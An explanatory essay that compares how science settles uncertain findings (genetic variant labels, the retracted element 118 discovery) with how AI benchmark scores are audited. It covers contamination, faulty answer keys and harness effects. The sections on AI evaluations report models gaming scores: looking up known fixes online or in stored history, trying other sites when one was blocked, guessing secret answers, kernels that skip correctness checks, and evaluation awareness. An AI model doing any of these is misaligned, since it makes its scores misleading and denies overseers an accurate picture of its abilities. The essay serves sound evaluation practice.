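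*Rates and Classification of Variants of Uncertain Significance* (Chen, Facio and colleagues, 2023) covers 1.69 million people who had genetic tests at one laboratory between 2014 and 2022. At least one uncertain variant was found in 41% of them, and 32% had only uncertain variants. The laboratory reclassified 7.3% of about 513,000 different uncertain variants, roughly 80% of them as benign or likely benign and 20% as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Among people whose variants were reclassified, only about one in ten had a variant that moved towards pathogenic.

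More than nine in ten uncertain variants were still uncertain at the end of the study, and they may well differ from the ones the laboratory resolved, so these figures don't mean that an uncertain variant has a 20% chance of being harmful. Reclassification took an average of 31 months for variants that turned out benign and 22 months for harmful ones, which is too slow to be much help to somebody deciding on cancer surgery.

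A finer label gives a better idea of *p*. Bennett, Karbassi and colleagues (2024), in *Distinct rates of VUS reclassification are observed when subclassifying VUS*, examined 151,368 variants at four laboratories that divide the uncertain category into low, middle and high groups. Moves towards benign were nine times as common as moves towards pathogenic in the low group, but only 1.4 times as common in the high group. No low-group variant became pathogenic or likely pathogenic for an inherited disease. Some of this stability may be due to a lack of reassessment, since the two laboratories that tracked every evaluation had assessed most of their variants just once. Geneticists were still piloting standard rules for these groups in March 2026, according to Biesecker, Rehm and colleagues (2026), in *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*.

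Whether to use a provisional label depends partly on whether doctors and patients respect it. Harmful variants in the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 greatly increase the risk of breast cancer, and some women with such a variant choose to have both breasts removed. For most other women with cancer in one breast, this operation does not lengthen life. In *Gaps in Incorporating Germline Genetic Testing Into Treatment Decision-Making*, Kurian, Li and colleagues (2017) surveyed 377 surgeons who had treated breast cancer patients in Georgia and Los Angeles. Half of the surgeons who saw the fewest such patients said they managed women with a BRCA variant labelled uncertain in the same way as women with a harmful one, as did 24% of those who saw the most.

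Kurian and colleagues also surveyed the patients, and estimated how likely a typical woman was to have both breasts removed:

| Test result | Women at higher risk of a harmful variant | Women at average risk |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful variant | 80% | 85% |
| Uncertain variant | 43% | 51% |
| No mutation | 34% | 42% |

Of the women with an uncertain result, 51% had the operation, but so did 42% of similar women with no mutation, so the uncertain result might account for only about 9 percentage points. Even that difference is doubtful, because only about 60 of the 666 women tested reported an uncertain result. The surgeons' answers are better evidence that people misunderstood the label.

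Later research is mixed. Nunez, Govind and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Variant of Uncertain Significance (VUS) Genetic Testing Results*, studied 326 women in Florida who could have had only the tumour removed. Of the 91 women with an uncertain variant, 23 (25%) had both breasts removed, compared with 35 of the 235 (15%) with a negative test. The abstract gives 39.7% and 24.8%, but those are the shares of women in each surgery group who had an uncertain variant. After adjusting for age, cancer stage and other factors, they found that women with an uncertain variant had roughly twice the odds of the larger operation (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.4). They did not know what the women had been told, and in some cases did not know whether the test came before the decision. Two earlier studies they cite found no such difference. *Risk Tier, Variant Certainty, and Real-World Care Patterns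 in Breast Cancer Patients* reviews similarly conflicting results and suggests that the effect depends on counselling and access to genetics experts. Some women have probably had surgery because of an uncertain variant, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many.

The ACMG's latest guidance, *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026), deals with this partly by limiting who receives the label. It recommends reporting uncertain variants that fit a patient's symptoms, but generally not those found in healthy people, where *p* is lower because the variant is less likely to be harmful. Patients and their relatives can also help to resolve the uncertainty. For example, if a sick child has a variant that neither parent carries, the variant is more likely to have caused the illness. Families may be the only source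 of such evidence, because 78% of the more than four million variants in ClinVar, a public database, have each been reported by only one laboratory.

Mighton and colleagues want laboratories to send variants to ClinVar even when they don't report them to the person tested. Other geneticists can then help to classify an uncertain variant without a healthy person being told about it, who might act on it. Patients and their advocates, who made up only 36 of the 828 people surveyed, generally wanted to hear about more uncertain results than doctors and laboratory staff thought wise. For research studies, where there is often less hurry, Mighton and colleagues say that investigators may prefer to gather more evidence before telling a participant, provided it doesn't take too long.

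Withdrawing a label is harder in genetics than in astronomy, where retractions of gravitational-wave alerts have usually gone out within about an hour. *Imprecision Medicine*, from the Brotman Baty Institute, describes a review of 5,158 patients' records. In 26 cases, a laboratory had changed a variant's classification in ClinVar but never told the patient or the doctor. Under current guidance, patients, doctors and laboratories share responsibility for passing on such changes. Andrew Stergachis, one of the researchers, complains that this means no one takes responsibility.

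### Element 118

The rules for naming new chemical elements are stricter. An element gets a permanent name only after an outside panel, convened by the international unions of chemistry and physics, decides that the discovery is sound. Until then, it has a placeholder name that spells out its atomic number, the number of protons in its nucleus. Element 118, for example, was called "ununoctium", or one-one-eight.

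In 1999 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory fired krypton ions at a lead target and reported three atoms of element 118. It had identified each atom from a chain of six alpha decays, each of which removes two protons and two neutrons from the nucleus. Physics World's *Element 118 disappears two years after it was discovered* (2001) quotes the team's leader, Ken Gregorich, as saying that such a chain "unambiguously signalled" the element. The laboratory's article was headlined *Discovery of New Elements Makes Front Page News*. Ken Moody, a physicist at another laboratory, told Science News in *Researchers take an element off the table* that there had been no real reason to disbelieve the claim, because it agreed with a theoretical prediction.

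Laboratories in Germany, Japan and France then looked for the element and found nothing, according to Physics Today's *Element 118 Bows Out* (2001). Further runs at Berkeley also failed. The team and some independent experts reanalysed the 1999 data with different software. In July 2001 the team announced that it was withdrawing the claim. Gregorich, Loveland and colleagues give the reason in *Non-Observation of the Production of Superheavy Nuclei*: "The reported chains are not in the original data files."

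All but one of the authors endorsed the retraction, which the journal published in 2002. After a misconduct investigation, Berkeley fired one of the authors, Victor Ninov, despite his objections. The New York Sun's *Researchers* reports that he had fabricated the results. The same article covers a Russian and American team's 2006 announcement that it had made three atoms of element 118 using a different reaction. The team put the chance of a mistaken identification below 1 in 10,000. Even so, the element did not get its permanent name, oganesson, until 2016.

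The naming system worked in 1999 in that the false discovery never received a permanent name that would have had to be withdrawn. But it could not stop the laboratory from calling the result a discovery. Under the decision rule, the team should have waited. The three reported atoms had already decayed, so nobody urgently needed to act on the result, and a colleague could have searched the original files for the decay chains with little effort. The early claim did prompt other laboratories to look for the element, but they spent their time trying to reproduce a result that the original data did not support.

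### What a sound label states

A reader should be able to tell from a label what to do next and when to expect an update. The table lists what a label needs to include, with an invented example from a genetic test.

| The label should state | Example |
|---|---|
| What was seen | A one-letter change in BRCA2, in a woman of 44 with breast cancer |
| What has been ruled out | A sequencing error, because a second method found the same change |
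| What has not been ruled out | That the change is harmless and unrelated to her cancer |
| What would change the status | Whether her two aunts who had breast cancer carry it too |
| Who will decide, and by when | The laboratory, which will write to her and her doctor within six months |
| What may be done meanwhile | Choose treatment from her tumour and family history, as if the variant had not been found |

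Existing labels rarely include all of this. Mighton and colleagues encourage laboratories to recommend specific follow-up tests on their reports, which would show readers what could change a result's status. But Richards and colleagues suggest that doctors ask from time to time whether anything new is known, which sets no deadline for the laboratory. The CoLD scale, unlike the Torino scale, does not specify who decides a result's status.

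Writing the label can also reveal a check the team has missed. Listing what it had ruled out in 1999 would have required the Berkeley team to consider whether anyone had independently found the three decay chains in the original data.

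## Why do AI evaluations produce surprising scores that are wrong?

Like the Berkeley team, people who test AI systems have original records they can check, but they usually publish only a single percentage summarising them. A surprising percentage may mean that the AI is better or worse than anyone thought, or that something is wrong with the test.

### How a score is made

A *language model* is a program trained on a vast amount of text to write replies. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure what a model can do. The *harness* is the software that gives the model its tasks and tools, and scores its answers. The *transcript* is the full record of what the model wrote and did while attempting a task.

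SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, is a typical example. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. Each task comes from a real problem that programmers reported and fixed in public software. The harness gives the model a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. The model works as an *agent*, meaning it can take many steps, such as reading files and running programs, before it submits a change. The harness then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set checks that the problem is gone, and the other checks that nothing else has broken. The model must pass both sets to pass the task, and its score is the percentage of tasks it passes.

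A harness should score what the model did, which may differ from what it wrote. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that tells a customer it has booked a flight. The harness needs to check whether the reservation is in the airline's database.

Scores also contain random error. GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions, has only 198 of them. If a model has a 77% chance of answering each one correctly, the standard deviation of its score is

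$$\sqrt{\frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{198}} \approx 0.03$$

or 3 percentage points. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, by a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself, reports that one model scored between 74% and 80% when the wording of the instructions and other settings varied. Chance alone could explain that spread. The errors described below are mostly systematic.

### Training-data contamination

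*Training-data contamination* means that a model's training data included test questions or answers. It is a serious risk for benchmarks like SWE-bench Verified, since AI companies train their models on public software.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly for this reason. It first suspected a problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting to have a particular name, which the task description didn't give. The transcript showed that the model had learned the name from release notes for a later version of the software. Tasks like this are accidental negative controls, because a model that uses only the description should fail them.

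OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. All three could recite the official fix or details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given them away, so OpenAI used another model to check the most striking cases for hints. These results show that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training. OpenAI does not estimate how many points this added to their scores.

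Contamination may also explain a strange result from reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems and a program rewards correct answers, which makes similar answers more likely in future. Rewards given at random should teach the model nothing about mathematics. But in 2025 researchers found that random rewards raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B model by 21.4 points on the MATH-500 benchmark. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research.

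Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested whether the model already knew the problems. They showed it the first 60% of each one and asked it to continue. It often wrote out the rest of the problem word for word, and it gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems without seeing the whole question. Llama 3.1-8B, a model of similar size from the American company Meta, managed 2.4%. Qwen's apparent memory disappeared on the newest tests:

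| Benchmark | Problems Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed word for word | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0% | 0% |

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen, but random rewards gave no reliable gain. They also found that the standard chat format had lowered the untrained model's score on MATH-500, and that much of the improvement there came from learning to cope with the format rather than from new mathematical ability.

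Qwen had almost certainly seen MATH-500, but researchers still disagree about whether this is why random rewards worked. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the contamination explanation, arguing that its own training problems did not overlap with Qwen's. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study that found gains in other model families too, and considers the question open. Long sums are also quite different from the problems in MATH-500, so random rewards might have failed on them for reasons unrelated to contamination. Still, anyone who tested only Qwen on MATH-500 would have greatly overestimated how well random rewards work in general.

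### Answer leakage and reward hacking

*Answer leakage* occurs when a model finds the answer to a task during the test, in its files or on the web, even if it never saw the task in training. *Reward hacking* is getting a high score by exploiting the scoring rule without doing the intended task, for example by making a program pass its tests without fixing the problem. The US standards institute NIST calls these "solution contamination" and "grader gaming", and points out that answer leakage can affect even a benchmark that is newer than the model.

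NIST counts both as cheating even if the model broke no explicit rule and could not have known what the evaluators wanted. If the model did not do the intended task, its score does not measure what the evaluators think it does, and can also be unfair to models that stick to the task.

In late 2025 NIST used a language model to search the transcripts of its own past tests for cheating, and people checked the successful cases, which were few. OpenAI's GPT-5 used solutions published online to succeed three times on a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, and OpenAI's o3 did so once. Another OpenAI model passed five of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks by satisfying the tests without properly fixing the problem. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess the secret answer to at least one hacking challenge, but none guessed correctly. NIST warns that its search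 may have missed some cases.

Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, found far more leakage when it audited Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark designed to improve on SWE-bench Verified. Jain describes the audit in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. Cursor had another AI model review all 731 transcripts without showing it which attempts had passed. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where Opus had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Most of these fixes came from the public web and some from the software's own stored history. Jain calls this reward hacking, but in the terms used here it is mostly answer leakage.

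Cursor then removed the stored history, blocked most internet access and ran the tests again. It did the same with SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark:

| Benchmark | Model | Ordinary harness | Leaks closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
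| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

The 63% makes the effect on the score look larger than it was. Opus 4.8 had looked up the answers to tasks worth about 55 of its 87.1 points, but its score fell by only 14 points when the leaks were closed, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answers. Some of the 14-point drop may not be due to leakage, because removing internet access also removes legitimate help, such as online manuals.

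The leaks more than doubled the newer model's measured lead over the older one on SWE-bench Multilingual. Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the ordinary harness, but by only 6.0 points with the leaks closed.

Cursor competes with Anthropic, so it has an interest in showing that Claude's scores are inflated. But the SWE-Bench Pro score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell even more, and Jain says Cursor does not consider that model's ordinary score reliable. The audit does support Jain's preference for benchmarks built from private software, such as Cursor's own.

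NIST may have found less cheating because it tested earlier models. That would fit Cursor's finding that Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on either benchmark. However, NIST and Cursor used different search tools and instructions, and Jain notes that models tried to cheat more often when told to work without stopping.

In one of Cursor's transcripts, the agent could not reproduce the reported problem because the test computer had a newer version of the software. It concluded that somebody had already fixed the problem and went looking for the fix. This is close to *evaluation awareness*, which is when a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested. Such awareness is a particular concern in tests of how a model behaves, because a model might behave well only when it suspects a test, and blocking the internet would not prevent that.

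### Faulty tasks and answer keys

A model can also lose points for correct work. OpenAI examined 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common fault was a test that required some detail of the official fix, such as the name of a new function, and so rejected other correct solutions. Other tests checked for features that the task description did not mention.

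That comes to about 82 of the 500 tasks. If none of them could be passed honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Faults like these also increase the advantage from contamination, because only a model that remembers the official fix knows the function's name.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Then it audited that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers in a separate review judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the tasks that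 the filter had not flagged, so the true share could be higher.

Most of the faults lowered scores. In one task, the description showed a line of text starting with one space, but the hidden tests required two. Some tests, however, checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. This was the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the AI-assisted review.

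By the engineers' figures, about 25% of the benchmark's tasks have faults that should make an honest solution fail, not counting tasks whose tests are too easy. A model without access to the answers should therefore score at most about 75%. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% in Cursor's ordinary harness and 73.0% with the leaks closed. The limit is not exact, because a model can sometimes guess what a faulty test requires, but a score as high as 87.1% is a good reason to look for leaks.

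Physics benchmarks have similar problems. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, wondered why models scored poorly on them when physicists found the same models very capable. The team, mostly at Yale University, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on 502 questions from four benchmarks. The original scoring systems rejected its answers to 250 of them, and physics PhD students reviewed every one:

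| Cause of the rejection | Questions |
|---|---|
| Faulty question or answer key | 143 |
| Correct answer that the scoring software rejected | 95 |
| Real mistake by the model | 12 |

One question asked how long an electron took to reach a detector but gave neither its speed nor the distance. In another case, the model gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6), and the software marked it wrong because the answer key had the equivalent expression √6*P*/18.

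Two people reviewed 196 of the questions and gave different causes for 56, which a third review then settled. Most of these disagreements were about whether the question or the software was at fault, and only 22 involved a possible mistake by the model. Even if the model had been wrong in all 22, its real mistakes would have been at most 34 of the 250.

However, the count of 12 mistakes makes the model look more reliable than it is. On two of the benchmarks, the team reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, with up to five attempts per question. When the team later ran the model four times on the sound questions from one of these benchmarks, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, it averaged 78.7%, far above the original 47.3% but still wrong about a fifth of the time. The reviewers also saw an AI's preliminary review, which may have influenced them. Nobody reviewed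 the 252 accepted answers, and this uneven scrutiny left in faulty questions that happened to favour the model.

The largest correction is also the hardest to verify. GPT-5.6-Sol had a published score of 32.3% on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, but Ansari and colleagues measured 82.6% on 56 of the 70 problems before repairing any of the questions. They could not see the official solutions or which answers the official scorer had rejected, so they worked out their own solutions. As a result, they know that the two procedures gave scores about 50 points apart, but not exactly why.

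Even carefully reviewed benchmarks can contain many errors. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the benchmark.

One quick way to find wrong answer keys is to look for questions on which many models give the same answer and it differs from the key. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tried this on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that 12 models from three companies all disagreed with the key on 69 questions and gave the same answer as one another. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved.

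On MMLU, unanimous disagreement with the answer key was a very strong sign that the key was wrong, but it missed most of the wrong keys. Earlier reviewers had already corrected 85 keys in the same set, and the models had unanimously disagreed with only 34 of those. Agreement among twelve models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), a study of questions about images, found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with the 26–27% expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

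Wrong answer keys don't always change which model comes first. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, an AI auditor flagged 125 questions as doubtful. Removing them raised each of the 12 models' scores by two to three points and left their order almost unchanged. In cases like this, the errors matter less for choosing between models than for judging whether a model is accurate enough to use.

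### The same model in a different setup

Even with sound tasks and no leaks, two teams can get very different scores from the same model if they use different harnesses, which give the model its tools and instructions. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. There is no single correct harness. Using the same one for every model makes comparisons fairer, but one designed for a particular model gives a better idea of the most that model can do.

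The choice of provider can matter even more. A provider is a company that runs a model on its own computers and sells access to it, and several often offer the same model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that when Epoch AI tested some providers on GPQA Diamond, the model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through some and below 40% through others. Some providers cut answers short, returned nothing or refused requests when they were busy. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which it does not normally do, so a careful evaluator would probably see a smaller gap. But someone who did not look at the transcripts could easily conclude that the model was bad at science.

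The computer an agent works on also affects its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running the same Claude model in the same harness with six limits on memory and processing power. With the strictest limits, 5.8% of tasks failed because of technical faults such as running out of memory. With no limits, only 0.5% failed this way, and the score was 6 points higher.

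The extra resources raised the score only partly by preventing crashes. Up to three times the recommended resources, crashes fell but the score did not change significantly, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose because the model could use methods that needed a lot of memory, which made the test easier. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless they know the setups matched.

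A fault in the harness can also affect one model and not another. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts an Anthropic engineer's story about a new model that seemed much better than the old one at querying a database. The new model tended to limit how many results it asked for, which happened to avoid a fault in the harness. When the engineer repaired the fault, much of the improvement vanished.

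### Errors in both directions

These errors can hide one another. Imagine a benchmark of 200 tasks, of which 50 are faulty and reject every honest solution. A model can solve 80% of the other 150, which is 120 tasks. It also finds the published answers to half of the 80 tasks it would otherwise fail. Its score is

$$\frac{120 + 40}{200} = 80\%$$

which happens to equal its true success rate on sound tasks. If the evaluators close the leak but keep the faulty tasks, the score falls to 60%. If they remove the faulty tasks but leave the leak open, it rises to 90%. They get the right answer again only by doing both, and a team that had expected 80% would probably not have looked for either problem.

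Surprisingly low scores can be wrong, but people tend to accept them as a sign of the model's limits, while they suspect cheating when a score is surprisingly high. In the physics audit, GPT-5.6-Sol had correctly answered many questions that were counted against it. A falsely low score can also be dangerous. OpenAI uses evaluation results to help decide whether a model is safe to release, and warns that faulty tests can misrepresent the case for its safety. If a model fails a test of a dangerous skill because the provider cut its answers short, the company may release it without the safeguards it needs.

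## How is an unexpected AI result checked before it is reported?

People who test AI systems can check a surprising score in much the same way as a physicist checks a surprising measurement, and in some respects their job is easier. They have transcripts to read, and repeating a test often takes hours instead of months. A sensible order, roughly from cheap to expensive, is:

1. Run the benchmark's official solutions through the harness as a positive control. If they fail, something is wrong with the tasks or the setup.
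2. Compare the score with the same model's scores on similar benchmarks.
3. Read the transcripts, especially those of successes that nobody expected.
4. Close any leak and run the affected tasks again.
5. Try the model on tasks that it cannot have seen.
6. Let outsiders repeat the test.

### A jump on one benchmark

In May 2026 the AI company Poolside was training a model called Laguna M.1 to write software. Staff found that its score on SWE-Bench Pro had jumped 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. According to *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026), this would have put it first on the leaderboard, above much bigger and more mature models.

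The team was immediately suspicious because the model had not made a similar jump on other benchmarks. A large improvement in programming ability should raise scores on most programming tests, while a leak in one benchmark raises only that benchmark's scores. The team soon found that the task files contained the official fixes and that the model had been looking them up. Somebody had reported this leak publicly the year before. Poolside removed the fixes from the files.

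After finding a fault that explained the jump, the team kept reading transcripts and found that the model was also looking for answers on the public web. When the team blocked the main site that hosts the original software, the model tried others, sometimes without success. Blocking the whole internet wasn't practical because some tasks need downloads and people want a programming agent to search the web.

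Telling the model not to copy published solutions reduced the cheating but did not end it. Adams and colleagues still think the instruction is useful, because evaluators can fairly penalise a model for breaking a rule it was given. They are also building AI reviewers to search the transcripts, but these catch only the kinds of cheating people already know about, so staff still read samples themselves.

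Some transcripts are hard to classify. In one, an agent working on a graphics problem found a related program on its author's website and took ideas from it without copying it. Human programmers often do this. Evaluators should decide whether to allow it before they see how it affects the score, for the same reason that physicists choose their cuts before looking at the data in the signal region.

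Poolside caught the problem before announcing a record. But Adams and colleagues don't report the score after the repairs, so nobody outside the company can tell whether any of the improvement was real.

### Running the suspect tasks again

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86.81% on BrowseComp with several copies of the model working together. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Evaluators can't cut off internet access during the test, because searching the web is the task. Anthropic found a leak after it had published the score.

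The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records what happened next. In March, an improved search for cheating flagged 11 problems that the model had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaked answers and ran those problems again, and the model solved eight of them. Losing the other three lowered the score by

$$\frac{3}{1266} \approx 0.24\ \text{percentage points}$$

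to 86.57%. If Anthropic had simply marked all 11 answers wrong, the score would have dropped to about 85.94%, which would have been too harsh, since the model could solve most of the problems honestly. Anthropic did take this cheaper approach for a single copy of the model. It marked three flagged answers wrong without a rerun, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

When Anthropic ran the same check on another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model solved only 5 of its 11 flagged problems on the second attempt. At its overall score of about 82%, it would have solved about 9 of 11 typical problems. The flagged problems were probably harder than average, perhaps because a model searches longer on hard problems and so is more likely to run into a leaked answer. An evaluator therefore can't assume that, without the leaks, a model would have done as well on the flagged problems as on the rest.

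The correction to Opus 4.6's score is only about a quarter of the standard deviation from random error, so it should hardly change how anyone rates the model. It is still useful because it shows readers how many leaks Anthropic looked for and found. *Search time Contamination*, a paper about models that find test answers while searching, recommends that developers report their safeguards against this alongside their scores. Anthropic's correction still has a gap because, for the single copy, the company rechecked only the best-scoring setup and not the other points on the same chart.

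If the model learned the answers in training, blocking a website and rerunning the test doesn't help, so the evaluators need new tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, at first showed scores on the public test set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles. The model had trained on puzzles from that set. Anthropic replaced those scores with results from a semi-private set that it had not used for training, and corrected its description of the training data.

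### Testing the test

Datacurve, a company that makes data for training and testing AI, tried to prevent both kinds of leak in *DeepSWE*, its benchmark of 113 programming tasks based on active public software. According to Epoch AI, people wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public software, and the agents work without internet access.

Within days of the DeepSWE benchmark's release in May 2026, Kim ran each official solution through the harness to see whether it passed (*Auditing DeepSWE*, 2026). All 113 failed. Kim did not announce that the whole benchmark was broken, because 113 separate faults were much less likely than one fault in something that all the tasks shared. The fault was in Kim's own setup, which lacked a piece of software that the harness needed. With that installed, 109 solutions passed. The other four failed again when Kim ran each one alone.

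This check took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar. Kim did not establish why the four tasks failed. The tasks might have been faulty, their tests might have given inconsistent results, or software they depend on might have changed since Datacurve wrote them. Even if all four were impossible to pass, they would lower a model's score by at most 3.5 points.

In June Datacurve published revised scores. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) explains that the company had removed unreliable tests from some tasks and fixed problems caused by changes in other software. The harness now also grades each solution in a clean environment, separate from the one the agent worked in. Datacurve searched the public software for anything resembling its solutions, found nothing, and concluded that this kind of leak had not affected the old scores.

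Datacurve ran ten combinations of model and effort setting on both versions. Eight of the scores changed by less than 4 points, and the order at the top stayed the same. But Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%, much more than the 2-point uncertainty Datacurve gives for the new score. The old setup had probably lowered the model's score. Because Datacurve changed the tests and the environment together, its published comparison can't show which change was responsible. Changing one at a time would have shown this, but it would have taken more runs.

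### Speedups that outsiders could test

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a surprising result before it had found the main fault in it. Its AI CUDA Engineer uses language models to write *kernels*, small programs that do calculations on graphics chips. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports the company's claim that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than common operations in PyTorch, a widely used AI library.

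In the technical paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested the system on the 250 tasks in the KernelBench benchmark. It produced a kernel at least as fast as PyTorch's on 186 of them. The median speedup over all 250 tasks was 1.34 times, but a few kernels seemed to run more than 50 times faster.

Sakana had already caught the system cheating in early tests by reusing PyTorch's results, and had thrown those results out. As at Poolside, another fault remained. The company also released more than 17,000 kernels, so outsiders could run them. Two days after the date on the paper, Sakana posted an update, reproduced in *AI CUDA Engineer*, thanking readers for testing the kernels and discovering that the system had cheated. A fault in the evaluation code had let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana apologised, repaired the code and promised to revise the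 paper.

A simple calculation can expose some false speedups before anyone examines the code. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update by the benchmark's developers, gives the example of multiplying two tables of numbers, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. This takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion of the relevant operations per second, so the job needs at least

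$$\frac{137 \times 10^{9}}{990 \times 10^{12}\ \text{per second}} \approx 0.14\ \text{milliseconds}$$

Moving the data in and out of memory takes at least 0.03 milliseconds, but this can happen at the same time as the arithmetic, so the limit is still 0.14 milliseconds. The lab calls this limit the "speed of light". A kernel that seems to run faster than the limit has either skipped some of the work or caused the timer to record too short a time. A kernel that comes very close to the limit is also worth checking, because real programs have delays that the limit doesn't include.

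The lab also lengthened many tasks that had finished within microseconds. Much of their measured time had gone into starting the kernel, so the results were a poor measure of the kernel's quality. Even after these repairs, the lab strongly recommends that people inspect high-scoring kernels, because models keep finding new ways around the checks.

Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana later measured how much such faults could inflate a result. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), they ran an improved system on 200 of the KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they left out the tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49. Some fake speedups had reached 50 to 120 times, large enough for one to distort an average. If 199 kernels are 1.5 times faster and one falsely appears to be 100 times faster, the average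 is about 2, while the median is still 1.5.

That was a new experiment with newer models, so it doesn't show how many of the February kernels were sound. Other researchers still take precautions with those kernels. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its results with Sakana's on 59 tasks. For each task, it uses Sakana's fastest supposedly correct kernel unless a review finds cheating or code that merely calls PyTorch, in which case it tries the next fastest.

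Sakana should have checked the 50-fold speedups more carefully before announcing them, since they were the least plausible results and there were few of them. But because it published the kernels, readers found the mistake almost at once. They would have had much less to check if it had released only the percentages and averages.

### Keeping the questions secret from the developer

Outside testers face a problem that Sakana's readers did not, because the most advanced models and the best test questions are usually both private. Either the evaluator has to show the company the questions, which it might later train on, or the company has to hand over the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, which competitors would like to copy. Companies have usually promised by contract to keep the questions confidential and not to record them.

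In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot that relies less on promises. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes running the model on the evaluator's questions inside a sealed computing environment, where the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and Google cannot see the questions. Both sides can confirm this protection with cryptographic checks. The checks matter because the environment runs on Google's own cloud service, and without them the evaluator would have to take Google's word that the protection is in place.

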